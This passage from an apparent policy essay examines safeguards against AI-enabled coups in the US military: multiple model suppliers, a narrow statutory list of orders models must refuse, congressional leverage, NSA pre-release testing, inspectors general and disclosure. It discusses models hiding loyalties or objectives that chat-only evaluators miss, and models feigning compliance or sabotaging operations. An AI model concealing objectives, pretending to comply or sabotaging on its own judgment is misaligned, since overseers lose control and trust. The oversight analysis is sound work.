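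Real officers are less independent than the calculation assumes. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh found that soldiers in a coup tend to join whichever side they expect to win. Models from different companies may also share habits, because they learn from much of the same text. But the calculation still supports the advice in *AI-Enabled Coups* that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to take over. The Pentagon has bought from several suppliers, mostly for other reasons. The calculation also shows how much training matters, since a single model that obeyed such an order only 5% of the time would be safer than the three.

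### Refusal as a safeguard and as a veto

A court martial can convict an American soldier for refusing a lawful order or for obeying a plainly illegal one. A model trained on the same principle would refuse to help arrest members of Congress. Unlike Anthropic's two exceptions, this refusal would in theory deny the Pentagon nothing it has paid for, because a contract clause that allows all lawful purposes gives it no right to unlawful uses.

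In practice, somebody has to decide what is unlawful. Two federal courts spent about half a year on whether the government could exclude Anthropic and reached different answers. A model can't settle such questions in a few seconds during a battle, with only the facts an officer has typed in. If it refuses wrongly, nobody can court-martial it, and unelected company employees wrote its rules. This is the best argument for calling the refusal an unaccountable veto.

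How far a model's refusal acts as a veto depends on whether people can still do the job without the model. If it declines to draft an order, a staff officer can draft it by hand, but has to take personal responsibility for doing so, and the army loses some time. If nobody in the headquarters remembers how to plan without the model, its refusal is final. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills soldiers need. The two senators who proposed this may have been thinking of jammed networks, but keeping those skills would also make refusals much less dangerous.

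It therefore seems worth having models refuse a narrow set of orders. Congress could write a short public list of flagrant cases, such as using force against lawmakers or judges, or stopping an election, and require every supplier's model to refuse them. Each refusal would be logged for an independent office to read. The model should decline openly and do nothing more, because a model that pretended to comply, or decided by itself to sabotage an operation, would be using a power nobody gave it. Ordinary combat decisions should stay off the list, since a mistaken refusal could get people killed and officers can usually answer for their orders afterwards.

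A developer that adds such refusals voluntarily takes a legal risk. The D.C. Circuit reads "manipulate" broadly enough to cover even limits that a company trains into its model for good reasons, so the Pentagon could try to exclude a supplier because of those limits. A statute requiring the refusals would remove most of that risk.

### What Congress can limit

Congress has more authority to check the Pentagon than anyone else, but it may not use that authority this year because the annual defence bill is still stalled. According to Greenberg Traurig, committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the House and Senate versions in mid-November. If the compromise doesn't become law before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic-led committees start again.

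On AI, the Senate's bill sets out what supervision and intervention require, while the House's tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more discretion, the Arms Control Association reports. Similar requirements in a Senate bill published by the U.S. Congress apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and operators must be able to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could interpret those phrases broadly enough to weaken the requirements. Rules that keep a person in charge also do little to prevent a coup by that person, so the requirement in the Senate committee's text that systems comply with the law matters more here.

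Committees can also withhold small sums to get officials' attention. The contents list of U.S. Congress' *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's defence bill, includes two limits on travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. Another section would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress receives a briefing on a laboratory project. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, wants to restore its investigations subcommittee and examine contracts with private companies.

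Secrecy weakens this check but doesn't remove it, because lawmakers can read classified material but can't discuss it in public. In 2003, after a briefing on the warrantless surveillance that followed the September 2001 attacks, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting his staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. A newspaper revealed the programme to the public more than two years later.

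### Who tests the models

Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are powerful enough to need review. Developers may then give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other partners, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days.

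A month is long enough to measure how well a model can hack, which is the order's main concern. It is probably too short to search for a hidden loyalty, and capability tests reveal little about whom a model would obey. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, so on military questions the department is evaluating models it buys for itself. That gives it good access, but also a reason to find the models safe enough to use.

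The government has kept both the exact tests and the review framework confidential. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass and hackers could learn what works. But without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed any test or how hard the test was. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework.

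Outside evaluators are more independent but have less access. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. An evaluator who can only chat with a military model would probably miss a hidden objective too.

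The government decides who gets clearance to examine classified systems, so it can choose its examiners or turn them all away. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, is a precedent for giving outsiders clearance. It has advised the Pentagon on secret subjects, including nuclear weapons, since about 1960, and a section of the Senate's bill would modify its role. A similar group could examine military models and report its findings to both Congress and the Pentagon, though its members would depend on the government for their clearances.

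### Inspectors general and disclosure

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal departments. The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with security clearances and can demand documents, so it could compare a model's logs with officials' claims. It can also investigate the head of the department. In December 2025 it found that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had broken department policy by sending details of planned air strikes over Signal, a commercial messaging app. But the finding came nearly nine months after the messages, and an inspector general can only recommend action.

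Secrecy harms oversight by the Pentagon's inspector general less than it harms the other checks, but the law lets the defense secretary stop an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence if this is necessary for national security. The inspector general then has to tell Congress. The president can do more, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

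When rules are disclosed, committees can ask whether officials follow them, and engineers can recognise breaches. But the documents most relevant to control are often the least visible. The Pentagon blacked out the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's agreement, and the quoted text of the Accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' reports.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because an enemy could use a list of targets or a description of exactly what makes a model fail. It would gain little from reading that military models must refuse to spy on American politicians, or that two officials must approve any change to a model's instructions. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to publish the rules for their models' behaviour, and governments could do the same for military versions while keeping operations secret. The Pentagon has published its directive on autonomous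 weapons since 2012, without any obvious harm.
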